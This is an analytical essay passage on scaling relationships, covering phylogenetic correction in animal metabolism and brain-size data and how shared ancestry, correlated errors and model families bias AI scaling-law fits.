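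The correction doesn't always change the slope. Gavrilov, Golubeva and Bushuev (2023), in *Metabolic rate, sleep duration, and body temperature in evolution of mammals*, fitted data from 1,817 species of mammals and birds with and without it. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

| Group | Species | Uncorrected exponent (95% interval) | Corrected exponent (95% interval) |
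|---|---|---|---|
| All mammals | 817 | 0.735 (0.723–0.747) | 0.735 (0.717–0.753) |
| Marsupials | 84 | 0.753 (0.731–0.775) | 0.746 (0.721–0.771) |
| All birds | 1,000 | 0.648 (0.638–0.658) | 0.679 (0.659–0.699) |
| Perching birds | 587 | 0.668 (0.648–0.688) | 0.642 (0.615–0.669) |
| Other birds, without ostriches and their relatives | 404 | 0.691 (0.673–0.709) | 0.708 (0.681–0.735) |

Correcting for ancestry left the mammals' slope the same to three decimal places, even though λ, the measure of how far relatives resemble each other, was 0.87. But the correction widened the interval by half, so it just includes Kleiber's exponent of 0.75, which the uncorrected interval just excludes.

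In birds, correcting for ancestry changed the slope itself, from 0.648 to 0.679. The uncorrected slope for all birds is lower than the slope for either perching birds or the other large group. Perching birds (sparrows, crows and their relatives) are mostly small and have a metabolic rate about a third higher than other birds of the same mass, so pooling the two groups raises the left-hand end of the line and flattens it. Dodds and colleagues mention an older example, in which Lasiewski and Dawson found slopes of 0.724 for perching birds and 0.723 for the rest, but 0.668 for all birds together. Correcting for ancestry raises the pooled slope because it gives less weight to the single ancient difference between the groups. The uncorrected interval excludes 2/3, but the correction makes it plausible again.

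Griebeler and Werner's analysis of 519 mammals went further and compared the correction with other explanations. They fitted 16 models to each of 17 orders, to marsupials, to placental mammals and to all mammals together. Each model used a line with a free slope, a line with a slope fixed at 0.75, a line with a slope fixed at 0.67 or a curve, and corrected for ancestry, body temperature, both or neither. They ranked the models by AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants (lower is better).

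For all mammals together, the best model was a straight line with both corrections and a slope between 2/3 and 3/4. Within individual orders, the data favoured 3/4 for rabbits and hares, even-toed hoofed mammals, and kangaroos and their relatives, but 2/3 for armadillos, opossums, and sloths and anteaters. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the study had only eight even-toed hoofed mammals and six species of sloths and anteaters. The evidence against a single exponent is better for the large orders. Among 236 rodents, for instance, the best models excluded 3/4.

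The study's result on curvature deserves less confidence, and it doesn't show that the bend is an artefact of ancestry. Without the correction for ancestry, the curve scored about 10 points better than the line. With it, the curve scored 160 points worse, or 33 worse when the models also included temperature. But a curve with zero bend is a straight line, so the best curve can never fit worse than the best line. With 519 species, the penalty for the extra constant is only about 2 points, so the curve should trail by no more than that. A deficit of 33 or 160 points suggests that the program failed to find the best curve, or that the scores weren't comparable. Many of the other fits failed to converge. When Griebeler and Werner instead compared the models by the scatter around them, the curve did better for all mammals.

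The largest disagreement between corrected and uncorrected slopes comes from soil animals. Ulrich, Hoste-Danyłow and colleagues (2015, *Temporal patterns of energy equivalence in temperate soil invertebrates*) collected more than 77,000 worms, mites, insects and other invertebrates from a 10-by-20-metre plot in a Polish forest. They related each species' population density, total biomass and total energy use to its body weight. Over many samples, the corrected and uncorrected slopes had an average correlation of 0.63, so one accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other.

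These slopes describe whole populations, not the metabolism of single animals, and population density varies much more at a given body size than metabolic rate does. The correction was also cruder, as it counted branchings in a classification and reduced them to a single variable. Ulrich and colleagues take the result as evidence against the old claim that ignoring ancestry distorts the significance tests but not the slope. The result is good evidence that the choice of method matters for any particular sample, but it doesn't establish a bias, because two methods that are both right on average can still disagree from sample to sample. Correcting for ancestry also didn't consistently favour the theory under test, in which a population's energy use doesn't depend on body size. It moved 48% of the slopes for energy use closer to that prediction and 29% further away.

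### Within a species and between species

None of this shows whether a slope between species also holds within a single species. Wang and Zhao's data can test this because they include 3,767 measurements from 174 species, each measured at several body masses and temperatures. The average exponent within species was 0.760, almost the same as the 0.768 between species. The exponents for individual species had a standard deviation of 0.07, and fish had steeper slopes than worms or insects.

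Temperature affects metabolic rate more strongly within a species than between species. Warming from 10 to 20 °C multiplies the rate by about 2.3 within a species, but the line fitted between species implies a factor of only about 1.8. All but two of the 174 species responded more strongly than that line implies. Wang and Zhao attribute the difference to adaptation. Fish from cold water have evolved a faster metabolism than tropical fish would have at the same temperature, which offsets part of the effect of living in colder water. Using the line between species to predict how a warmer lake affects its trout would therefore underestimate the effect, even with a perfect correction for ancestry.

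### One curve or many lines: brains and bodies

For about a century, biologists have described brain size as a power law of body size, with the same two candidate exponents as metabolism. One theory ties brain size to the body's surface area and predicts 0.67, and another ties it to energy use and predicts 0.75. Large datasets fitted neither exponent. Slopes differed between orders of mammals, and they were lower among close relatives than among distant ones, as Felsenstein had noticed for other traits. To explain this, biologists proposed that each order has its own scaling rule, or that body size evolves quickly and brain size catches up later.

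Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, suspected the straight line instead. They collected brain and body masses for 1,504 species of mammals and corrected for ancestry with a method that also lets evolution run faster on some branches of the tree than on others. When they fitted a separate line to each of ten groups, the groups of larger animals tended to have the lower slopes. So they added one term to the usual equation:

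log(brain) = a + b·log(body) + c·(log(body))²

The local slope at any body size is b + 2c·log(body), so a negative c bends the curve downwards. The estimate of c was −0.019, so the slope drops by about 0.04 with every tenfold increase in body mass. From the smallest mammals to the largest, it drops by about 44%.

A small bend like this can look like a difference between orders of mammals. Suppose the local slope is 0.65 for a 10-gram mammal and about 0.42 for a 10-tonne mammal, which is a million times heavier. A biologist who fits one line to mouse-sized animals and another to whales will get slopes close to those two figures and may conclude that whales follow a different rule. Each group covers too little of the range to show the bend, so each looks straight.

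One explanation needs ten separate lines, with 20 constants in total, and the other needs a single curve with three. Venditti and colleagues compared them using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, allowing for the extra constants. On their scale anything above 2 counts as support, and the curve scored 156 against the separate lines. Letting the curve differ between orders didn't significantly improve the model.

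For their 1,182 bird species, separate lines for each order beat a single line by 13, but a single curve beat the separate lines by 34. A researcher who compared only the two straight-line models would have wrongly concluded that the orders of birds follow different rules.

The curve could also explain the low slopes among close relatives. Mammals have tended to grow larger over evolutionary time, so recent branches of the tree fall at larger body sizes, where the curve is flatter. This explanation is more speculative than the curve itself because it also depends on that trend in body size.

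The cause of the bend is unclear. Venditti and colleagues tested two candidates, brain wiring in 104 species and metabolic rate in 572, but the bend remained after they accounted for each. They also tried curves that level off at large sizes and got almost the same fit. The data therefore establish the shape of the curve between a shrew and a whale, but not how much the brain of a still larger mammal would weigh.

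A year later, the same team found a possible source of the curve within species. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) first extended the curve to 4,679 species, including reptiles, fish and insects. For 376 vertebrate species, they had data on at least ten individuals each, so they could split each animal's body size into its species' average and its own departure from that average. They then estimated a separate slope for each part.

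The average slope was 0.41 within species, compared with 0.59 between species. This means that a given difference in body weight goes with a smaller difference in brain size among individuals of one species than between species. Larger species also had lower within-species slopes, and once the model accounted for the slopes within species, the relationship between species no longer curved.

Baker and colleagues conclude that patterns within species produce the curve across species, but the link is loose. Among the species with positive slopes, body size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in slope. An individual's weight also varies with food and season while its brain size does not, which would flatten the slopes within species for reasons unrelated to evolution. The gap between 0.41 and 0.59 is still an important warning, because it remains after a correction for ancestry.

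### Brain size, neurons and cognitive ability

Biologists often measure how "brainy" a species is by comparing its brain with the size expected for its body, which depends on whether they fit a straight line or a curve. In Baker and colleagues' example, a straight line predicts that a sperm whale's brain weighs about 12 kilograms. The real one weighs about 7.8, so it appears to be a third smaller than expected. The curve predicts about 7 kilograms, which makes the same brain slightly larger than expected. Any study that used the straight line to connect relative brain size with intelligence contains this error, which is worst for the largest animals.

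Absolute brain size avoids the problem, and it did better in the best-known comparison of many species on the same tests. For *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, the animal first learns to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in through the open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to resist grabbing at the food it can see. In the other, the animal repeatedly finds food in one container, then watches the experimenter move it to another and has to search the new one. In an analysis that took ancestry into account, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of scores across species, ahead of brain size relative to the body.

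Some birds are an obvious exception to this result. Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows in 2016, and the birds performed about as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. Either brain volume is the wrong measure of size, or the test is a poor measure of ability, because an animal that has encountered glass before may do well on the test without having much self-control.

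Neuron counts support the first possibility. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A raven's performance is less surprising if the number of neurons matters more than brain volume.

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex puts humans ahead of elephants, but not ahead of every animal. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than anyone has been able to show.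 If they aren't, the count needs another adjustment. But if researchers adjust a measure of size until the ranking looks right, they can no longer use it to test whether size predicts ability.

In 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave survey participants descriptions of how four unnamed animals behave in the wild. Two were a bird and a primate with similar numbers of neurons, and the others were a bird and a primate with about twice as many. On the whole, participants judged the behaviour of the animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, and rated birds and primates with similar counts about equally.

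Hiding the animals' names was sensible, because most people already have opinions about monkeys and parrots. But the survey measured how intelligent each animal sounded in a written description, which depends on which behaviours field biologists have recorded and which of those the researchers chose to include. More participants would make the average ratings more precise, but the sample would still contain only two birds and two primates, too few to establish a trend within either group.

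### From animals to AI

Writers on AI, including Beren Millidge in *The Scale of the Brain vs Machine Learning* (2022) and Scott Alexander in *Neurons and Intelligence* (2019), have used these comparisons as evidence that intelligence scales with size. They argue roughly that species with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons seem to have similar abilities even though their brains are organised differently. They conclude that the amount of computing material matters more than the details of the design, so larger artificial networks should be more capable too.

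The comparison of birds with primates is the best part of this argument. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and the two lineages evolved larger forebrains separately, so birds count as an independent second case.

Thirty-six species, though, may contain only a handful of independent cases in which a lineage evolved both many neurons and unusual abilities. Great apes, crows, parrots, elephants and toothed whales account for most of the animals people call highly intelligent, and the species in each group inherited much of their large brain size from shared ancestors. The statistical correction accounts for this only if its model of evolution is about right, and a model of steady random change fits brain evolution poorly. Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for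 mammals.

Other traits also changed as primates gained neurons. Venditti and colleagues list social life, diet, longer maternal investment and the combination of forward-facing vision with grasping hands among the possible reasons primate brains grew. Any of these could improve an animal's performance on tests designed by humans, who are also primates, whatever its effect on the number of neurons. Causation may also run the other way. Where solving problems helps animals survive and reproduce, natural selection can favour both a larger brain and better wiring, and a plot of ability against size will then make the effect of wiring look like an effect of size.

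Comparing individuals of one species removes some of these differences, and the relationship becomes much weaker. In 2015, Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of human brain volume and intelligence tests and found a correlation of about 0.24, so volume accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in scores. Brain volume varies little among people, which lowers the correlation, and genes or childhood nutrition could affect both volume and scores. The effect could still be strong over a larger range, but the fact that species with larger brains do better doesn't show that a particular brain would do better if it were larger. That claim needs separate evidence, as it did for temperature and metabolic rate.

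The argument from animals supports the modest claim that nervous systems with more neurons can support more complex behaviour, and that more than one kind of brain can do this. Many AI researchers would find that plausible without the evidence from birds. The stronger claim, that ability grows at a predictable rate with size, requires a scale of ability on which equal distances mean the same thing. Metabolic rate has such a scale, in watts, yet biologists still dispute its exponent despite having data on 1,817 species. The cylinder test is scored as the percentage of successful trials, and ravens have already reached the maximum of 100%. A ranking of species can show that ability rises with neuron count, but it can't provide an exponent, so an AI developer can't use it to work out what doubling the size of a model would achieve.

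## How AI models are related to one another

Researchers have to compare AI models with each other to learn what doubling a model's size achieves, but these models, like species, can be related. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) starts from the observation that developers build most new models on existing ones, reusing their training data or parameters. A leaderboard of a hundred models may therefore look more like Felsenstein's 200 daughter species than like a hundred separate experiments.

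### How models come to resemble each other

The most closely related models share parameters. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new data, as two teams did with Mistral 7B to make OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha. They can also merge models by combining their parameters, or quantise a model by storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A quantised model is nearly a duplicate of the original, and Yax and colleagues found that the match gets closer as models get larger.

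In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, so the student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own model's text to train Qwen models from its competitor Alibaba. The resulting models started from Alibaba's parameters but got some of their behaviour from DeepSeek's model.

Models without a common parent may still have been trained on the same text. OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B come from three different organisations, but each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Designs also spread between organisations. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are both "decoder-only" models, which use a single stack of layers, whereas Google's Flan-T5 has one stack for processing the input and another for generating the answer. People also take methods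 with them when they change jobs. Four of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper also co-wrote the paper on Mistral 7B, a rival company's model, later the same year.

Developers who have no contact with each other can still aim for the same benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) lists the scores of several Qwen models that answer questions about images. A 7-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on one benchmark scored 2 points higher on it than an untuned version ten times its size, but 14 points lower on a benchmark that requires reading text in images. If several developers tune for the same test, their models will all score higher on it than expected for their size, and the reason won't appear in any record of the models' ancestry.

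### A family tree from sampled text

Many of these links are undocumented, so Yax and colleagues infer them from how models complete text. Their method, PhyloLM, is adapted from population genetics. To compare two populations, geneticists choose a set of genes and count how often each variant, or allele, occurs in each population. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and a completion as an allele.

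The prompts are lines of mathematics or computer code, cut off between the 20th and 100th characters. A useful prompt has several plausible continuations, unlike "May the force be with", which every model would complete with "you". Each model completes each of 128 prompts 32 times. When two models have different token vocabularies, and so divide words differently, the researchers compare only the first four characters of the completions.

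The similarity of two models is then

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each model's answers that a given completion makes up, and the sums cover all completions of all prompts. Suppose that for a single prompt one model writes "like" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20%, while another writes each half of the time. S is 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86. Identical habits give 1 and habits with no overlap give 0. The genetic distance is −log S, which is 0.15 here.

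A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the table of distances into a tree. It repeatedly joins the two models that are closest to each other, after allowing for how far each is from all the rest. Yax and colleagues tried this on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their history. The method recovered the true tree with the mathematical prompts, but with the code prompts it misplaced the root, although it got the branching right.

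They then applied it to 111 open models, from 70 million to 176 billion parameters, and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia, Falcon and GPT-3 models were mixed together, perhaps because they share web data. The closed models are harder to place. For 31 of them, the researchers suspected that the provider's chat interface adds text to the prompt, which would mean the models aren't completing quite the same "gene".

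The distances also predicted scores on six benchmarks. Yax and colleagues fitted a regression to all families but one, predicted the scores of the remaining family, and repeated this for each family. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, so the distances account for roughly half of the variation. Within single families, the average correlation was 0.64, though some of those correlations were calculated from very few models.

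The distance between models partly reflects their ability. This is useful for estimating a new model's ability with little compute, but it is a drawback in a measure of ancestry. On the tree, Llama models group together by size as well as by version.

### Fingerprints and provenance tests

*LLM DNA*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, compares models by their whole answers instead of the first few characters. The researchers gave 600 prompts to 305 models from 153 organisations, turned the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers, and compressed each model's lists into one short vector. They treated models with similar vectors as related.

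They tested the method on 83 pairs that Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, records as related, and on 83 random pairs. Their best classifier sorted 93% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for one that used PhyloLM distances. However, each test set had only about 33 pairs, and the task was fairly easy because two models picked at random usually differ in many ways. It would be harder to distinguish a model's descendant from a model that was only trained on the same web pages.

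A much cruder baseline in the same test classified two models as related whenever they came from the same organisation. It identified only a third of the documented relationships. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so most recorded descent is between models from different organisations. This result may matter more for scaling research, because researchers who group models by developer will miss those relationships.

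The vectors also suggested origins that developers had not fully documented. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2 say that they started from Llama but don't specify which version. Vicuna 7B's vector was among those of the base Llama models, and Orca 2 13B's was among those of the Llama models that Meta had tuned for chat.

*LLM DNA* cites two methods from 2025 for testing a single pair of models. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena compare the tokens that the two models produce, while Zhu and colleagues look for correlations between their parameters. Matching parameters are better evidence of descent, because two teams can independently build models that produce similar text but have practically no chance of arriving at the same billions of parameter values. The parameter test requires access to the parameters, which the developers of closed models don't publish. It also can't detect a model trained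 only on another model's text.

### Shared mistakes

Any two good models will agree on most correct answers, so researchers who study how similar models are compare their wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and fewer options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%.

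Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on the first leaderboard, the only one where the team could check it. Accuracy made a larger difference on the second leaderboard. The regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share wrong answers over 13 points more often than two average models.

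More accurate models may make more similar mistakes because they are converging, but also because the questions they still get wrong may each have one especially plausible wrong option. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since two models that both gave the right answer would appear to share a mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this problem by comparing 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes still became more alike as models improved, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

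*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among sentences on which human annotators disagreed about equally. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so ambiguity to human readers explains little of the original correlation. The models may find the same sentences hard for some other reason.

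Correlations between models' forecast errors can make the models look more alike than they are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two people independently picked probabilities at random, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half of the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86.

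Family membership explains only part of the resemblance between models. Among Bugaud's 17 image models, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Much of the correlation between families could come from questions that are hard for every model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) adjusts for each question's difficulty and each model's ability before comparing 276 pairs of models, and the two most similar pairs were both from one family. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Models with correlated errors are still not interchangeable. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models disagree widely, which is possible when their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

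These numbers compare models' answers question by question, so none of them gives the correlation that matters for a scaling fit. A scaling plot has one point per model, and the fit depends on whether related models lie above or below the curve together. If all models fail the same hard questions, every score drops, but the slope need not change. Kohli's nine judges would therefore not count as only 2.2 points on a scaling plot. To find the relevant correlation, a researcher would have to fit scores against compute and then compare the residuals of related models.

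### When the family tree is a network

No published study appears to have applied a full phylogenetic regression to the slope of an AI scaling relationship. The closest is *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which predicts a model's benchmark results from those of its relatives but does not correct a scaling slope for shared ancestry. One version averages the relatives' results, and the other adds a penalty that keeps the estimates for parent and child models close together.

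A correction like the biologists' would need a covariance matrix for the models' errors, and the standard way to get one is from a tree. Merged models don't fit on a tree. Suppose that A and B are unrelated models whose errors each have a variance of 1, and that someone merges them. If the new model's error is the average of theirs plus a small change of its own, with a variance of 0.1, the matrix is:

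| | A | B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Merged model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

No tree can produce these numbers, because if the merged model shared one branch with A and another with B, then A and B would also have to share some history. A researcher who uses a tree anyway must attach the merged model to one parent and enter zero for the history it shares with the other, which counts repeated evidence as new. The distilled Qwen models raise the same problem. *LLM DNA* places them near other Qwen models, so a tree based on its distances records what they got from Alibaba but not what they got from DeepSeek.

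This is less damaging than it sounds, because generalised least squares needs only a valid covariance matrix, and a network of model ancestry can supply one. Choosing the entries is harder. A merged model may well score higher than both of its parents, so the 0.5 in the table is a guess.

A tree based on documented fine-tuning also misses methods and data that spread between companies. It starts a new family with each base model and treats families as unrelated, even if all of them adopted the same training trick in the same year. Linguists have a similar problem because their trees usually rely on words inherited from a common ancestor, and Jäger explains that such words, by definition, never link two language families. *Looking forward* (2025) mentions recent attempts to model the parts of language history that don't branch like a tree.

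Filling the gaps with distances measured from outputs, as in PhyloLM, is circular. It is like building an evolutionary tree from body mass, rather than from DNA as biologists do, and then using it to correct a regression on body mass. Capable models make similar mistakes whatever their origin, so a matrix based on outputs would show the largest models as close relatives. The regression would then treat the upper end of the curve as a few repeated observations and could attribute part of the effect of size to ancestry.

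Two further differences affect branch lengths. Biologists' samples rarely include ancestors, but leaderboards list Mistral 7B alongside its own descendants. Some AI models are also separated by very short branches. If a quantised copy is 0.01 units of branch length from the original, a chance difference of one point in their scores becomes a standardised contrast of 1/√0.01 = 10. This contrast doesn't change the slope, because the two models used the same training compute, but it inflates the estimated scatter and widens the interval. Adding an allowance for measurement error to the diagonal of the matrix largely solves the problem.

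It is also unclear what a branch's length should measure. If it measured the amount of fine-tuning data, then under Brownian motion 1,000 times as much data should move a model about 32 times as far. *LLM DNA* reports that a Llama 3 model's vector moved by 0.69 after fine-tuning on 10 mathematical examples and by 0.80 after fine-tuning on 10,000. This is one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the amount of fine-tuning data is a poor substitute for evolutionary time.

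Published records sometimes omit a relationship between two models because nobody outside the companies knows about it. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the 14,042 questions (22%), and gave different wrong answers to only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A tree based on published records would count them as independent, although they behaved almost identically on this test.

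## Fitting one curve across many model families

Suppose family A has two models. One has 1 billion parameters and scores 20 on a benchmark, and the other has 10 billion and scores 30. Family B is newer and better trained. Its models have 10 billion and 100 billion parameters and score 45 and 55. Within each family, a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points, but a single line fitted to all four models rises by 17.5 points for every tenfold increase.

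The extra 7.5 points come from comparing one family with the other. On average, B's models are ten times larger than A's and score 25 points higher. Size accounts for 10 of those points. The other 15 are B's lead at equal size. At 10 billion parameters, for example, B scores 45 and A scores 30. Half of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale) is within these families and half is between them, so the pooled slope is 17.5, halfway between 10 and 25.

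Better training can also make size look less important than it is. Suppose the two families swap sizes but each keeps its own line. A's models now have 10 billion and 100 billion parameters and score 30 and 40, while B's have 1 billion and 10 billion and score 35 and 45. The pooled slope drops to 2.5. Both situations occur in practice. New families often include larger models than their predecessors, but many much smaller models now outscore OPT and Bloom, which date from 2022 and have about 175 billion parameters each.

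The pooled line in the first case has the wrong slope, even though it accounts for 84% of the variation in scores. More models wouldn't reveal the error, because with fifty at each of those points the slope would still be 17.5 and its interval would be much narrower. Correcting for the effective sample size would widen the interval again but wouldn't change the slope.

### A level for each family

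The obvious remedy is to give each family its own level and fit a common slope, b. If each level is a free constant, which economists call a fixed effect, the estimated slope depends only on comparisons within families, and in the example it is exactly 10. A family with only one model then has no effect on the estimate of b.

Many researchers use a random intercept instead, which can learn something from single-model families too. The cost is an assumption that a family's level has nothing to do with the size of its models. In the example this is false, and the slope becomes a compromise between 10 and 25:

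b = (10 + 25w)/(1 + w), with w = σ²/(σ² + mτ²)

Here σ² is the variance of individual models around their family's line, τ² is the variance of the family levels, and m is the number of models in each family. If the two variances are equal and each family has two models, w is 1/3 and the slope is 13.75, so half of the error remains. With ten models per family, spread across sizes in the same way, the slope would be 11.25.

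A single curve fitted across many model families can mix the slope within families with the slope between them. Adding each family's average size to the regression as a second predictor separates the two slopes. Baker and colleagues did the same for animal brains by splitting body size into the species average and each individual's difference from that average.

### A slope for each family, or one for all

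Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws allow families to differ in slope as well as level. They first reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few measures of capability that capture most of the differences between models. They then fit each family its own straight line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute. Finally, they use an S-shaped curve, shared by all families, to relate capability to performance on a downstream task. On this view, families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but equally capable models should do equally well on the task, whatever their family.

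Fitting a separate line to each family deals with the two-family problem, but 21 families require 42 constants for each measure of capability, and Ruan and colleagues had only 77 models. If a family has only two models, its line passes exactly through both points, so it also fits any luck in their scores.

Maia Polo and colleagues made the opposite choice in *Sloth* (2024). They assume that a few underlying skills drive all the benchmark scores, that each family has its own starting level in each skill, and that size and training data have the same effects in every family. This is useful in practice because one small model from a new family is enough to predict the scores of its larger models. In the example above, if a 1-billion-parameter model from a new family C scored 35, the common slope of 10 would predict 55 for a C model with 100 billion parameters, while the pooled slope would predict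 70.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, put this approach on a firmer statistical footing. The core of their model is

θ = α + βx

where θ is a model's latent skill (latent because researchers infer it and can't observe it), α is the level its family contributes, and x describes its size and training data. The slope β has no label for the family, so it is the same for all of them. With several skills, θ and α become lists and β becomes a table, but the logic doesn't change. A second equation turns skill into an expected benchmark score:

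score = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^−η), with η = λθ + b

The constant γ is the score expected from random guessing, such as 0.25 on questions with four options. The constant λ describes how strongly the benchmark depends on the skill, and b describes how easy the benchmark is.

A common slope is more likely to fit with an S-shaped curve than with a straight line through raw scores. On a benchmark where guessing earns nothing, an increase in size that raises η by 1 lifts one family from 50% to 73%, but a stronger family from 88% to 95%. These families seem to respond to size very differently on a plot of raw scores, although they have the same β. Some of the apparent difference between families therefore comes from the scale of measurement.

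The equation assumes that families differ only in their level, which is an empirical question. Cai and colleagues write that families can differ fundamentally in their sensitivity to size and data, yet their model gives every family the same sensitivity. Like any random-intercept model, it also draws the family levels from a distribution that doesn't depend on size. If the newer families are larger as well as better, the fit can attribute some of their advantage to size through β.

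Cai and colleagues describe their model families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. Their proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the number of families to grow while the number of models in each family and the number of benchmarks stay fixed, so adding a hundred Llama models would not satisfy it. The fit also does not uniquely determine the skills, because mixing them in new proportions leaves it unchanged. The team removes this ambiguity by deciding in advance that certain benchmarks measure only one skill each. A claim that mathematical skill grows faster with size than instruction following depends on that decision, but predicted scores need not.

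Cai and colleagues criticise Ruan's approach for giving each pair of family and benchmark its own coefficient, which they say leads to poor fit and weak predictions. Their team includes everyone who wrote *Sloth*, so they are judging a competing method. The criticism is still plausible, because most families have few models. A random slope is the natural compromise, since it lets families differ but pulls the slope of a family with two models towards the average.

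### What 4,000 leaderboard entries show

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much slopes differ on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The data included 4,281 usable entries submitted by March 2025 and about 88 million answers to individual questions. The six benchmarks cover instruction following, difficult mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and two kinds of multi-step reasoning.

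Many of the 4,281 models are fine-tuned, merged or quantised versions of a small number of base models, so far fewer are independent. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudoreplication and warn that it exaggerates precision and biases the results towards the dominant families.

Their regression relates each score to the logarithm of the number of parameters, and lets both the level and the slope vary between groups. It groups the scores by benchmark, architecture (119 groups, based on design and generation), contributor (878 groups, based mainly on the account that submitted the entry) and deployment type (choices such as chat tuning, merging and numerical precision). Combinations of these groupings also have their own levels and slopes. The table shows how much of the variation is attributed to each source. The first column comes from a version of the regression that leaves out model size.

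| Source | Share of variation in scores | Share of variation in slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 30% |
| Contributor | 9% | 17% |
| Architecture | 4% | 13% |
| Deployment type | 2% | 3% |
| Combinations of these | 27% | 37% |
| Unexplained | 15% | – |

To summarise how stable the slope is, Hardy and colleagues calculate a reliability:

R = β²/(β² + τ²)

where β is the average slope and τ² is the total variance of the slopes between contexts. A context is one combination of benchmark, architecture, contributor and deployment type. If every context had the same slope, τ² would be 0 and R would be 1. For the raw scores, R is 0.53.

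Rearranging the formula gives τ/β = √(1/R − 1) = √0.887, or about 0.94, so the standard deviation of the slopes is almost as large as their average. The published variances imply an average slope of about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the slopes are normally distributed, as the regression assumes, roughly a seventh of contexts have a negative slope, meaning larger models do worse.

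With a reliability of 0.53, the average slope can be clearly positive and size can help in most contexts, while the average remains a poor guide to any one of them. Hardy and colleagues conclude that quoting a single average scaling law for this leaderboard would be misleading. The average line accounts for only 13.5% of the variation in scores, or 26% after the regression removes differences in benchmark difficulty. The paper links 40% of the variation to size, but that figure includes the differences in slope between contexts.

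Benchmarks are the largest single source of instability, ahead of contributors and architectures. Their share rises to 53% when combinations that involve benchmarks are included. Much of the instability is therefore unrelated to ancestry. Some of it probably reflects the scale of the scores. On average, the entries answered only 12% of the mathematics questions correctly, and 30% of the science questions, where guessing among four options would earn 25%. Many models are too weak for a moderate increase in size to show on such tests. If a researcher could average over enough benchmarks to cancel out the differences between them, τ² would fall to 47% of its value and R would rise to about 0.70.

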